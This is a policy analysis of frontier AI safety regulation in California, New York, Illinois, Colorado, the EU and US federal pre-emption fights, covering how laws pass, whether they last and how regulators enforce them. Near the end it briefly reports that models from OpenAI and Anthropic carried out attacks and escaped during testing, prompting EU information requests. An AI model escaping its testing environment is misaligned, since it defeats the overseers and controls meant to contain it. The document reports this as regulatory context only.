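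Legislators rejected a request from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. Even after the amendments, these three groups would support the bill only if it changed further. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress remained opposed. The committee's list of supporters and opponents does not include OpenAI, Google or Meta.

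Anthropic was the only large developer to register support for SB 53. It praised the bill for relying on disclosure and avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill, SB 1047. It also argued that without such a law, developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete. AI safety groups, labour unions and civil society organisations also supported the bill. One of its sponsors, Economic Security California Action, had also sponsored SB 1047 and accepted a much more limited law in SB 53.

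The concessions didn't unite the legislature, and the decisive support came from the governor. The Senate had passed an early version by 37 votes to none, but the final vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The text had changed a great deal in between, so the two votes aren't directly comparable.

Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 is hard to reconcile with the main reason he gave for vetoing SB 1047. He had complained that SB 1047 covered only large, expensive models, but SB 53 is even narrower. It uses the same computing threshold and reserves most duties for companies with high revenue, so a small developer with a very dangerous model faces few of its requirements. SB 53's lighter duties probably mattered more to him than its coverage. The report may also have mattered, since he had asked for evidence and the bill drew on it. A law that only requires disclosure can also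 be justified with less certainty about the danger than one that can block a release.

Politics may also have helped SB 53 become law. Newsom had written in 2024 that California might act alone if Congress did not. A year later there was still no federal law on the most advanced models, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that he justified SB 53 by "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". Many more companies had also published safety frameworks by then, so the law required less change from them than it would have in 2024.

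Some people worked on both the European and the Californian texts. Bengio started work on the Code soon after the veto of the bill he had supported. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair for the Code's transparency rules and co-wrote the Californian report. CSIS thinks this overlap explains the texts' similarity better than the idea that Europe exported its rules. The overlap also means that the two processes are not independent evidence. Both arrived at published frameworks partly because they heard from many of the same experts and companies.

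### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed a path similar to California's, but within a single bill. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of further amendments. An early version required outside checks on developers. CSIS reports that this requirement met fierce opposition, and the signed law only requires developers to disclose whether they used outside checks. The amendments also removed protection for employees who report dangers, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

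New York also narrowed its bill's coverage. The earlier version included some cheaper models made by distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Legislators had probably added that provision with DeepSeek in mind. The final version drops the provision and uses California's revenue threshold of $500 million.

Some duties, however, became stricter or broader. The final law covers the risk that people lose control of a model, and it lowers the threshold for a catastrophic incident from 100 deaths to 50. New York also kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, although California allows 15 days. Lobbying therefore did not weaken every part of the law. Reporting sooner costs a company far less than an audit, which may be why the final law kept the deadline but dropped the outside checks.

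Illinois legislators kept a requirement in SB 315 that developers bring in outside evaluators, a provision that opponents had removed in both of the larger states. The bill's reporting deadlines and definition of a catastrophe match California's. A CSIS analysis that runs to June 2026 lists it as recently approved.

There are several possible reasons. In April 2026, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software weaknesses on its own, had renewed concern about safety even in the White House. Companies also already had to prepare for two state laws, so a third that added one duty was a smaller step. Or the coalition in Illinois may have been stronger. One case cannot show which of these mattered, but it is evidence against the idea that outside checks are politically impossible. Like RAISE and SB 53, SB 315 has no shutdown requirement and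 no duties for computing providers, and no state has revived either provision.

### Whether law only requires what companies already do

The people who drafted the first frameworks hoped that companies would test practices that the law could later require. In February 2026 Karnofsky concluded that this had partly worked. Much of the most promising legislation would essentially require companies to have a framework, but he had seen no legislation close to passing that would require ambitious safeguards or a pause. He wrote that in the current political climate it is much easier for a law to require something developers already do than something nobody does yet.

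He wrote this after SB 53 and RAISE had passed, so they can be used to check whether his description is accurate, but not to test a prediction.

| Duty | Existing practice when legislators considered it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Common among leading developers | Required in all three states and in the Code |
| Summarising safety tests when a model is released | Common, in varying detail | Required by SB 53 |
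| Reporting incidents to the government by a deadline | Not a standard part of frameworks | Required in all three states and in the Code |
| Sending the state summaries of risks from internal use | Not a standard part of frameworks | Required by SB 53 |
| Bringing in outside evaluators or auditors | Voluntary and irregular | Dropped in California and New York, required in Illinois, and required with exceptions in the Code |
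| Being able to shut a model down completely, on the state's terms | Not a standard part of frameworks | Dropped with SB 1047 |
| Checking customers who rent large amounts of computing power | Not a standard part of frameworks | Dropped with SB 1047 |

Karnofsky's claim fits the top and bottom of the table well, but not the reporting duties in the middle. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic says that the bill would formalise what many developers already do, but its examples are published frameworks and the reports that accompany new models. The letter mentions no developer that already reported incidents to a state within 15 days. None of the nine elements METR looked for in company frameworks was a duty of this kind.

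New duties can pass if they cost little and don't slow companies down. Sending a report takes a few people a few days. An audit is more expensive and can produce an embarrassing result, and a ban on releasing a risky model could make a company lose its lead. Karnofsky comes close to saying this when he notes that policymakers care a great deal about whether a practice would hold the industry back.

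The European Code goes furthest beyond what companies had done. Besides outside evaluation, it covers risks to society such as large-scale manipulation, which the American laws leave out. It also applies to more models, because the AI Act's threshold for the most powerful models is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's. CSIS cites estimates from May 2026 that put only three models above California's threshold and about fifteen more between the two thresholds. The real numbers are probably higher, because developers rarely publish their training compute. Anthropic, for example, expects SB 53 to apply to it even though none of its models is among the three. But the Code is voluntary, and the companies' own frameworks match much of it. The Code may go further than the laws partly because companies could refuse to sign it.

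Governments can influence existing practice. In May 2024, Britain and South Korea persuaded sixteen companies to promise safety frameworks, and many had published one by the time California required them by law sixteen months later. If it is easiest to require what companies already do, a voluntary promise one year may widen what legislators can pass the next. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators, which could likewise make audits easier to require.

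Companies can also lower their safety standards, and SB 53 does little to stop them. A large developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version within 30 days and justifies the change. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. It published the new policy and gave its reasons, as SB 53 requires.

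## Keeping a law in force after it has passed

Even after the governors' signatures, opponents of SB 53 and the RAISE Act can still ask the next legislature for a repeal, a court for an injunction, or Congress for a federal law that overrides the states. Other AI rules have already changed after adoption. Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect, the European Union postponed part of its AI Act, and President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI.

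### Why some reforms last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik follows six American reforms in the years after they passed. He found that the reforms that lasted had changed the politics around them. People who gained from these reforms organised to defend them. Companies made investments they would lose if the old rules came back. The reforms also weakened or divided the groups that had benefited from the old rules.

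Patashnik argues that airline deregulation lasted because it destroyed the system that had supported the old policy. Until 1978, a federal board protected airlines from competition. Congress then opened the market and set a date for the board to close, so airlines that wanted the old protection back soon had no regulator to ask for it. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks to pay for lower rates, and experts applauded it, but the lobbyists and the rules for passing tax bills stayed the same. By 2005, Congress had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code, many of which undid parts of the reform, according to *Reinventing Reform*, Kamarck's review of Patashnik's book.

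In an interview with the political scientist Matt Grossmann, Patashnik said that trouble is often predictable when a law's benefits are spread thinly and a few groups bear large, early losses. An AI safety law looks fragile by that standard. A law that requires weapons filters, for example, makes everyone slightly safer, but nobody can name a person it saved, and a handful of developers pay for it.

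Such laws can still last. In *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, Patashnik and Zelizer suggest that one way is for a law to create work for service providers, who may then defend it to protect their income. For AI, the obvious candidates are the firms that test models. By dropping compulsory outside checks, California and New York may therefore have also lost a future lobby for their laws. However, testing firms would defend even useless tests if they were paid to run them.

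Patashnik and Zelizer also stress speed. Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, was running within a year of its passage in 1965. Social Security began collecting taxes in 1937 but was not due to pay retirement benefits until 1942. It was losing popularity to a rival scheme that paid at once, so Congress brought the first payments forward to 1940.

These findings suggest four questions to ask about an AI law.

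| Question | The law is more likely to last if | It is at risk if |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains, and are they organised? | Testing firms or customers depend on it | The public is a little safer and doesn't notice |
| What would companies lose if it went? | They have hired staff and rebuilt their release process | They are waiting to see whether it takes effect |
| What power do its opponents still have? | Some of them now support it | They can take the same complaint to another legislature, agency or court |
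| When do costs and benefits arrive? | Both arrive soon | Companies pay first and the benefits come years later |

### Votes are a weak guide to survival

The risk that Congress will end or substantially change a programme is highest in the first decade. Patashnik cites research by Berry, Burden and Howell, which found that in each of a federal programme's first ten years, Congress had about a 1% chance of ending it and a 4% to 5% chance of either ending it or changing it substantially. If the risk is the same every year, about 10% of programmes end within a decade (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and between 34% and 40% end or change substantially. These rates are only a rough guide for AI laws, which mostly impose duties instead of spending money.

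Early support seems to help a law last. Patashnik and Zelizer cite evidence that Congress is more likely to amend a law that many members voted against. Patashnik told Grossmann that Congress is more likely to repeal a law backed by one party than one backed by half of each party. But there are striking exceptions, both among laws that passed with broad support and among laws that didn't.

In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare to protect older people from ruinous medical bills. The House passed the law by 328 votes to 72 and the Senate by 86 to 11, according to California Healthline's *When Health Repeal Was Catastrophic*. President Reagan had insisted that older people pay for it, and the richest owed up to $800 extra. Many of them already had similar insurance. Opponents also falsely claimed that everyone would owe $800, and support collapsed even among poorer people who stood to gain. About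 sixteen months later, the House voted 360 to 66 to repeal the law, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *House Acts on Protests by Elderly, Votes Repeal of Catastrophic Health Insurance*.

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 passed without any Republican votes, and Republicans fought it for a decade in Congress, the courts and state legislatures. It survived, but it lost the requirement to buy insurance, a tax on expensive health plans and a board meant to control costs, which the law's designers had considered essential for holding down spending.

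A law's survival or repeal therefore doesn't show whether it had broad support at the start. The 1988 vote showed what legislators thought before the people who had to pay had looked at the bill. A lopsided vote for an AI safety law could also come before the people who would pay for it have looked at it. Opponents may find it easier to remove a law's expensive parts than to repeal the whole, so a law that is still in force may have lost some of those parts.

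### Colorado replaces its law before it starts

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 (SB 205) covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or a school place. Companies that built or used these systems would have had to assess them for discrimination, manage the risk, and report to the state's attorney general. Because the law addressed unfair treatment rather than catastrophes, it is indirect evidence of what might happen to safety frameworks.

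Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI bill on 17 May 2024 "with reservations" and invited industry to help "fine tune the provisions" before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). A week later, business groups thanked him for his reservations and complained that legislators had not addressed most of the groups' concerns (AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis*, 2024).

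In 2025 the Colorado legislature could agree only to delay the state's AI law from February to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) names five leading Democrats who had pressed for the delay, including Phil Weiser, the attorney general, whose office was supposed to enforce the law.

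Events then moved quickly, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Polis sets up a working group to redesign the law |
| March 2026 | The group announces a policy framework |
| 9 April | Musk's company xAI sues, arguing that SB 205 is unconstitutional |
| 24 April | The US Justice Department files a complaint in support of xAI |
| 27 April | A judge approves an agreement between xAI and Weiser to suspend enforcement |
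| 1 May | Legislators introduce a replacement, SB 189 |
| 14 May | Polis signs it |

The replacement, SB 189, was popular with legislators. The Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2026) records a 5–0 vote for it in a Senate committee, and the House passed it 57–6, according to the Colorado House Democrats. It is also much weaker than the original law. Companies have to tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, and people can correct wrong information. But the privacy group EPIC says the bill removes "many important safety and testing requirements", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

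SB 189 takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*). Bargaining has continued over the detailed rules. Weiser scheduled a hearing on them for 26 October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*), and business groups asked him to reconsider his draft, partly because they wanted more time to comply (Law360, *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*).

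SB 205 did badly on all four questions. It never took effect, so no rejected job applicant used it and nobody had a benefit to lose. Its opponents included banks, employers and other firms that merely use AI. These firms far outnumber the few developers covered by SB 53, and they had little reason to prepare for the law.

Suppose a bank would spend 4 units preparing for the law, and would lose 6 if the law took effect while it was unprepared. It should prepare only if it thinks the chance of the law taking effect is above 4/6, or about 67%. A governor who asks for changes on the day he signs the law lowers every firm's estimate of that chance. Firms that have not prepared then want a delay, and each delay makes firms more likely to expect another. A firm that has already spent money on preparing might prefer to keep the law, so that its competitors have to do the same.

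It is harder to say what led legislators to abandon SB 205. Federal pressure can't have started the retreat, because the first delay came before Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, and the working group's framework came before the lawsuits. But legislators introduced the replacement four days after the agreement to suspend enforcement, so the lawsuits may have hurried them. The judge had not ruled on whether the law was constitutional.

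The near-unanimous votes for SB 189 are equally ambiguous. The working group may have won support by consulting people, or legislators may have voted for the bill because it asked less of companies. They also faced a deadline at the end of June, when SB 205, which they disliked, would otherwise have taken effect. Leading politicians' early doubts about SB 205 were clearly a bad sign, but they may have doubted it because its duties were hard to carry out, in which case more support would not have fixed the problem.

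### Europe postpones its high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act contains similar duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Parliament passed the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, while those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, were due to start a year later.

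The EU then amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission had proposed in November 2025. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the package took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, and moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, had called for a two-year pause. Companies also faced a practical problem, because the European standards bodies had fallen well behind schedule on the technical standards that were supposed to explain how to meet duties such as accuracy and human oversight. Without finished standards, companies could hardly be sure they were complying.

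The same firms also wanted the rules for general-purpose models postponed. The Code of Practice for these models was ready just in time, and the duties began in August 2025 as planned. This suggests that lobbying was not enough to delay the rules when guidance existed. But these rules were also easier for companies to accept, because the Commission could not impose fines under them for another year.

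The final text slightly favors the other explanation. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties start soon after the standards were ready, and by the two new dates at the latest. Legislators made those dates fixed, so companies get the full delay even if the standards arrive early. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but they also suit companies that simply prefer to wait. The two causes also overlap, because many of the experts who write technical standards work for the companies that will have to meet them.

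The Omnibus also made the law stricter in one area by banning AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The victims are easy to identify, and no respectable company wants to defend such systems. Patashnik's account would predict this difference, although one example can't confirm the account.

### What outlived the 2023 executive order

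President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers to give the federal government safety test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Biden issued it under presidential authority and existing statutes, without a vote in Congress. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The duty to report test results ended, but some of the work the order had started continued. The Commerce Department had created an AI Safety Institute to test models and develop guidance in support of the order. In June 2025 the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus more on competitiveness and national security. Federal agencies also kept the chief AI officers that the order had required them to appoint, because the new administration wanted them to speed up the government's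 use of AI.

The pattern fits Patashnik's account fairly well. The institute offered developers technical help, and the chief AI officers were useful to a president with different aims, but the reporting duty made work for companies without an obvious benefit to any organised group. However, Trump had campaigned against the order and might have kept whatever suited him regardless of who defended it. Revoking an order also takes only a signature, so its short life is weak evidence of how much support it had. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that a bipartisan draft bill in the House proposed in June 2026 to put existing federal AI programmes into law. This would make such programmes harder for one president to end.

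The most durable part of the order may be its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which California's SB 53, the Utah bill described below and the leading bill in Congress all use.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Companies that dislike state AI laws can fight them one at a time or ask the federal government to override them all (pre-emption). The industry's main argument is that different rules in each state are expensive to follow, especially for small firms. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 passed. It estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this estimate depends on the group's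 own assumptions.

| Date | Attempt | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year freeze on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 sets up a task force to sue states and denies some broadband funds to those with "onerous" AI laws | The Justice Department joined the Colorado case, which ended enforcement by agreement and without a ruling |
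| February 2026 | A White House letter opposes an AI safety bill in Utah | The bill died in the state Senate |
| March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not passed one |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposes a statement that federal law overrides laws like Colorado's | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would limit new state duties on AI developers | Its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it |

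The same idea was back within five months, even though the Senate vote had looked decisive. The 99 senators who voted together may have had different reasons, such as protecting children's safety laws or states' rights in general, so the vote doesn't show that they all support strict AI laws.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, as EPIC and others have pointed out. It can direct officials to sue, but a court has to agree with them. The Federal Trade Commission's proposal seems especially weak. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, finds no serious argument in the proposal that federal law overrides state law. Colorado had also already repealed the law that was the proposal's main target (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

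Federal pressure worked better against a bill that had not yet passed. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House, proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had no beneficiaries yet, and no company had spent money complying with it. Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in the June primary, with 69.5% of the vote, and plans to bring the bill back.

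A federal statute would be a more serious threat to state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The same month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze.

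The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning openness about risks, outside audits and incident reports. Openness and incident reports are also the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The word "new" might protect laws already in force, but the Act would set what lawyers call a ceiling, so a state could not add compulsory audits in 2027.

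On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress, and on 19 November Trahan released an outline that turns the ceiling into a floor, so that states could keep or pass stricter laws and only weaker ones would be preempted. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

This may have made the bill less durable. A floor protects the states' work, but a bill without Republican support might not pass, and Congress repeals such bills more often. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, fewer than the 60 they usually need to end debate, and Trump could veto the bill. A ceiling might attract enough Republicans for the bill to pass and last, but it would stop states from trying anything stricter.

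Public concern about AI may help the bill's supporters less than they hope. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But Patashnik considers polls taken when a law passes an unreliable sign of whether it will last, because most people have not yet seen its effects. He gives more weight to organised interests.

Those interests only partly align. At a debate on 1 December, the trade group's president, Matt Schruers, said that pre-emption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that companies want consistent national rules (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A developer that already complies with California's law could therefore support a federal version of the same duties, since it has paid to meet them and its rivals elsewhere may not have. It would have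 less reason to support a federal floor, because each state could still add different duties.

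## Preparing regulators to enforce the rules

Even if a law survives opposition, officials still have to enforce it. To do that, they need legal powers, staff who understand the technology, information about what companies actually do, and a reason to confront a powerful firm. In New York City, officials enforcing an earlier AI law had the power to act but very little information about what companies were doing.

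### A hiring law that was hard to check

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in 2023 and covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias by race and sex every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

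In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues tried to count how many employers complied. Their 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants.

About 95% of the 391 employers published no audit, but this doesn't show how many broke the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a person's judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer without a published audit may not use such a tool, may consider its tool a minor aid, or may be breaking the law. The 18 published audits would mean 90% compliance if only 20 of the employers used a covered tool, but 9% if 200 did.

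The published audits may also be unrepresentative. Auditors divide the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination in American employment cases. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, or employers with worse results may have decided the law did not apply to them.

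The city department had the same difficulty. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the department had missed, while the department had found one.

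Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department handled complaints inconsistently, kept incomplete records and seldom looked for violations on its own. Better complaint handling would help, and the department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. But an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her has no reason to complain, so the department would still have to look for violations itself.

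### Plans that companies write for themselves

Local Law 144 at least specifies what employers must measure. The state laws on advanced AI mostly let each developer write its own safety plan and then require the developer to follow it. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) analysed this approach using cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection.

They contrast management-based regulation with two older approaches. Under a technology rule, the regulator would tell the developer which classifier to install for the weapons filter. A performance rule would limit how much help attackers can get but let the developer choose how to meet that limit. Management-based regulation requires the developer to study the risk, write a plan and carry it out. It suits industries such as AI, where firms differ too much for one technology to fit them all and results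 are hard to measure.

Requiring companies to write their own safety plans makes the regulator's job harder. Coglianese and Lazer concluded that officials have to intervene at several stages of a company's work, and that it is often unclear what counts as good management. A food inspector can visit the plant, read the plan and the temperature records, and swab a surface. An AI regulator can read the plan, but needs the company's help or considerable expertise to test the model.

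Coglianese and Nash's *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations* describes the government as a "meta-regulator" that makes firms regulate themselves but can still judge whether they do it adequately. SB 53 gives California little power to make that judgment. Legislative staff noted in their analysis for the California State Assembly that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

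The penalties for breaking a plan therefore encourage developers to make cautious promises as well as vague ones. Suppose a proven violation costs the imaginary developer $10 million in fines, legal fees and lost business. Each row below shows a different promise about the same filter. The probabilities are invented.

| Promise in the framework | Chance of breaking it in a year | Chance that the state can prove it | Expected yearly cost |
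|---|---|---|---|
| The filter stops 95% of test attacks | 30% | 50% | $1.5 million |
| The filter stops 80% of test attacks | 2% | 50% | $100,000 |
| The company applies "adequate safeguards" | 2% | 10% | $20,000 |

Lowering the promise from 95% to 80% saves $1.4 million a year without making anyone safer. Stricter enforcement increases the incentive to lower it, and the saving would be $2.8 million if the state could prove every violation of a numerical promise.

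SB 53's current penalties are small for a large developer, and a strict promise can also attract staff and customers, so the incentive to promise less may be weak. It would become stronger if legislators raised the penalties without also setting minimum standards. Few researchers have measured such effects. In *Management-Based Strategies*, Coglianese and Nash (2006) found relatively few empirical studies of this kind of regulation in any industry.

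The most direct remedy is a legal minimum that requires every company to commit to stopping at least, say, 90% of a standard set of attacks. Someone would then have to choose and update the attacks, which is difficult while the tests are still changing. The law could also let the regulator send back a plan that is too weak or too vague to check. The regulator would then need expert staff, and developers would want a way to appeal.

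Legislators can also treat an honest failure more leniently than a false report. SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, according to the law firm ZwillGen. A regulator could reserve the largest fines for such statements and be lenient with a company that promptly reports a missed target and fixes the problem. Otherwise a company has little reason to publish a list of its failures, as Anthropic did in 2024. This leniency should not extend to a company that misses the same target every year, because that is no longer an honest mistake.

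### Anthropic's second document

Anthropic had to decide which of its promises to include in the plan SB 53 requires. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that on 19 December 2025 Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with the law. The company set out its plan in a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate.

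The new document describes how Anthropic sorts its models into tiers by what they can do, reduces their risks, protects their weights and responds to incidents. According to the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that followed in February, Anthropic wants to keep that policy focused on its most important safeguards against catastrophe and will use separate documents where legal requirements go further or differ.

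A suspicious reader could see this as a way to stop the state's lawyers from enforcing the ambitious promises. When Anthropic published the compliance document, its other policy still contained the promise to pause, the kind of commitment a cautious lawyer would least want to make enforceable.

Anthropic also has ordinary reasons for keeping two documents. The law has its own definitions of a catastrophe and of the models it covers. Anthropic revises its scaling policy often, and with a separate document it doesn't have to treat every revision as a change to a legal filing. The compliance document also covers some risks that the scaling policy no longer does, including cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, so it isn't simply a weaker copy.

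Keeping a promise out of the compliance document may not offer a company much legal protection. Because SB 53 lets companies weaken their frameworks, Anthropic could probably have dropped its promise to pause even if the promise had been in that document. The law's ban on misleading statements also covers what a company tells the public about managing catastrophic risks, wherever the statements appear. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because developers would be accountable for their frameworks or "face monetary penalties".

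The documents are better evidence than speculation about motives. The suspicious reading becomes more plausible if the developer consistently promises less in the compliance document than in the scaling policy about the same safeguard, but the ordinary explanation is enough if the documents differ mainly in definitions and subjects. A regulator could ask any developer with several documents for a table that matches the promises across them and marks which ones the developer considers binding.

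### What each regulator can do

The new laws give regulators very different powers, and there is much less information about their staff.

| Regulator | Main powers | Staff | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Demands information, tests models, orders changes and imposes fines | More than 140, over 40 of them in the safety unit | Several rounds of information requests |
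| California's Office of Emergency Services | Receives incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | No figure found | No figure found for reports received |
| California's attorney general | Sues for up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 | No figure found | Investigated OpenAI and sued it under older laws |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Oversees large developers, while the attorney general seeks fines | No figure found | None, because the law starts on 1 January 2027 |
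| Illinois | Developers must hire outside auditors from 2028 | No figure found | No audits due yet |

### Europe's AI Office

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. In extreme cases, the Commission can also restrict a model or take it off the market, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

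The office's staff may be too small to use these powers fully. The safety unit has roughly forty people, just over two for each of the eighteen or so models above the Act's threshold, according to an estimate of the number of models that CSIS cited in May. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Outside proposals call for many more people. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units together. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Both want strong enforcement, so their numbers may be on the high side.

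More money would solve only part of the AI Office's hiring problem. In 2025 the office advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, while leading AI companies often paid technical staff over $1 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The office could hire only EU citizens, and recruitment took so long that some candidates found other jobs. Britain's AI Security Institute accepts most nationalities for many technical jobs and had about 250 staff by August 2025. At least two people had moved there from the AI Office that year. But the institute had no law to enforce, so it could spend its time on research.

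The AI Office talked to companies informally in the year before its powers began, so it had a good idea of who had not responded, which New York City's department lacked. In late August 2026 it sent formal questions to more than thirty companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the informal talks. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes a second set of requests, on security, outside evaluation and monitoring, sent to developers of some of the most advanced models. Mondaq dates the first set to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates it to 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents AI companies in the EU, so he may have seen the letters.

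OpenAI and Anthropic had privately told the Commission about their models' attacks before making them public in July. In October the Commission asked both companies for more details. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission's later questions covered how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that by December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

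The companies could argue that the Act does not apply, because the attacks happened during testing and the Act has exemptions for research. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told reporters the rules do not apply during testing unless a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the courts accept this reading, the office can act after a model escapes but may have little power over the careless test that let it out. Some of the most dangerous work happens before release, so this could be a larger gap than the shortage of staff.

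The AI Office also needs information that companies do not volunteer. *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes three channels the office has opened for reports. Members of the public can complain about AI systems, but not about whether a developer meets the duties for general-purpose models. Businesses that build on a general-purpose model can complain about its developer. People who work with a developer can report it and answer follow-up questions anonymously. This last channel is probably the most useful for safety tests, since customers rarely know whether a company rushed a test.

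In November a group of campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament pointed out that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, which would help verify test results, but it has not said when they will be ready.

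### California's two agencies

California divides the work between the Office of Emergency Services, which receives information but cannot punish anyone, and the attorney general, who can go to court. The office has to set up a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, and it also receives the developers' confidential risk summaries. From 2027 it will publish anonymised summaries of incidents each year, according to McGuireWoods (2025).

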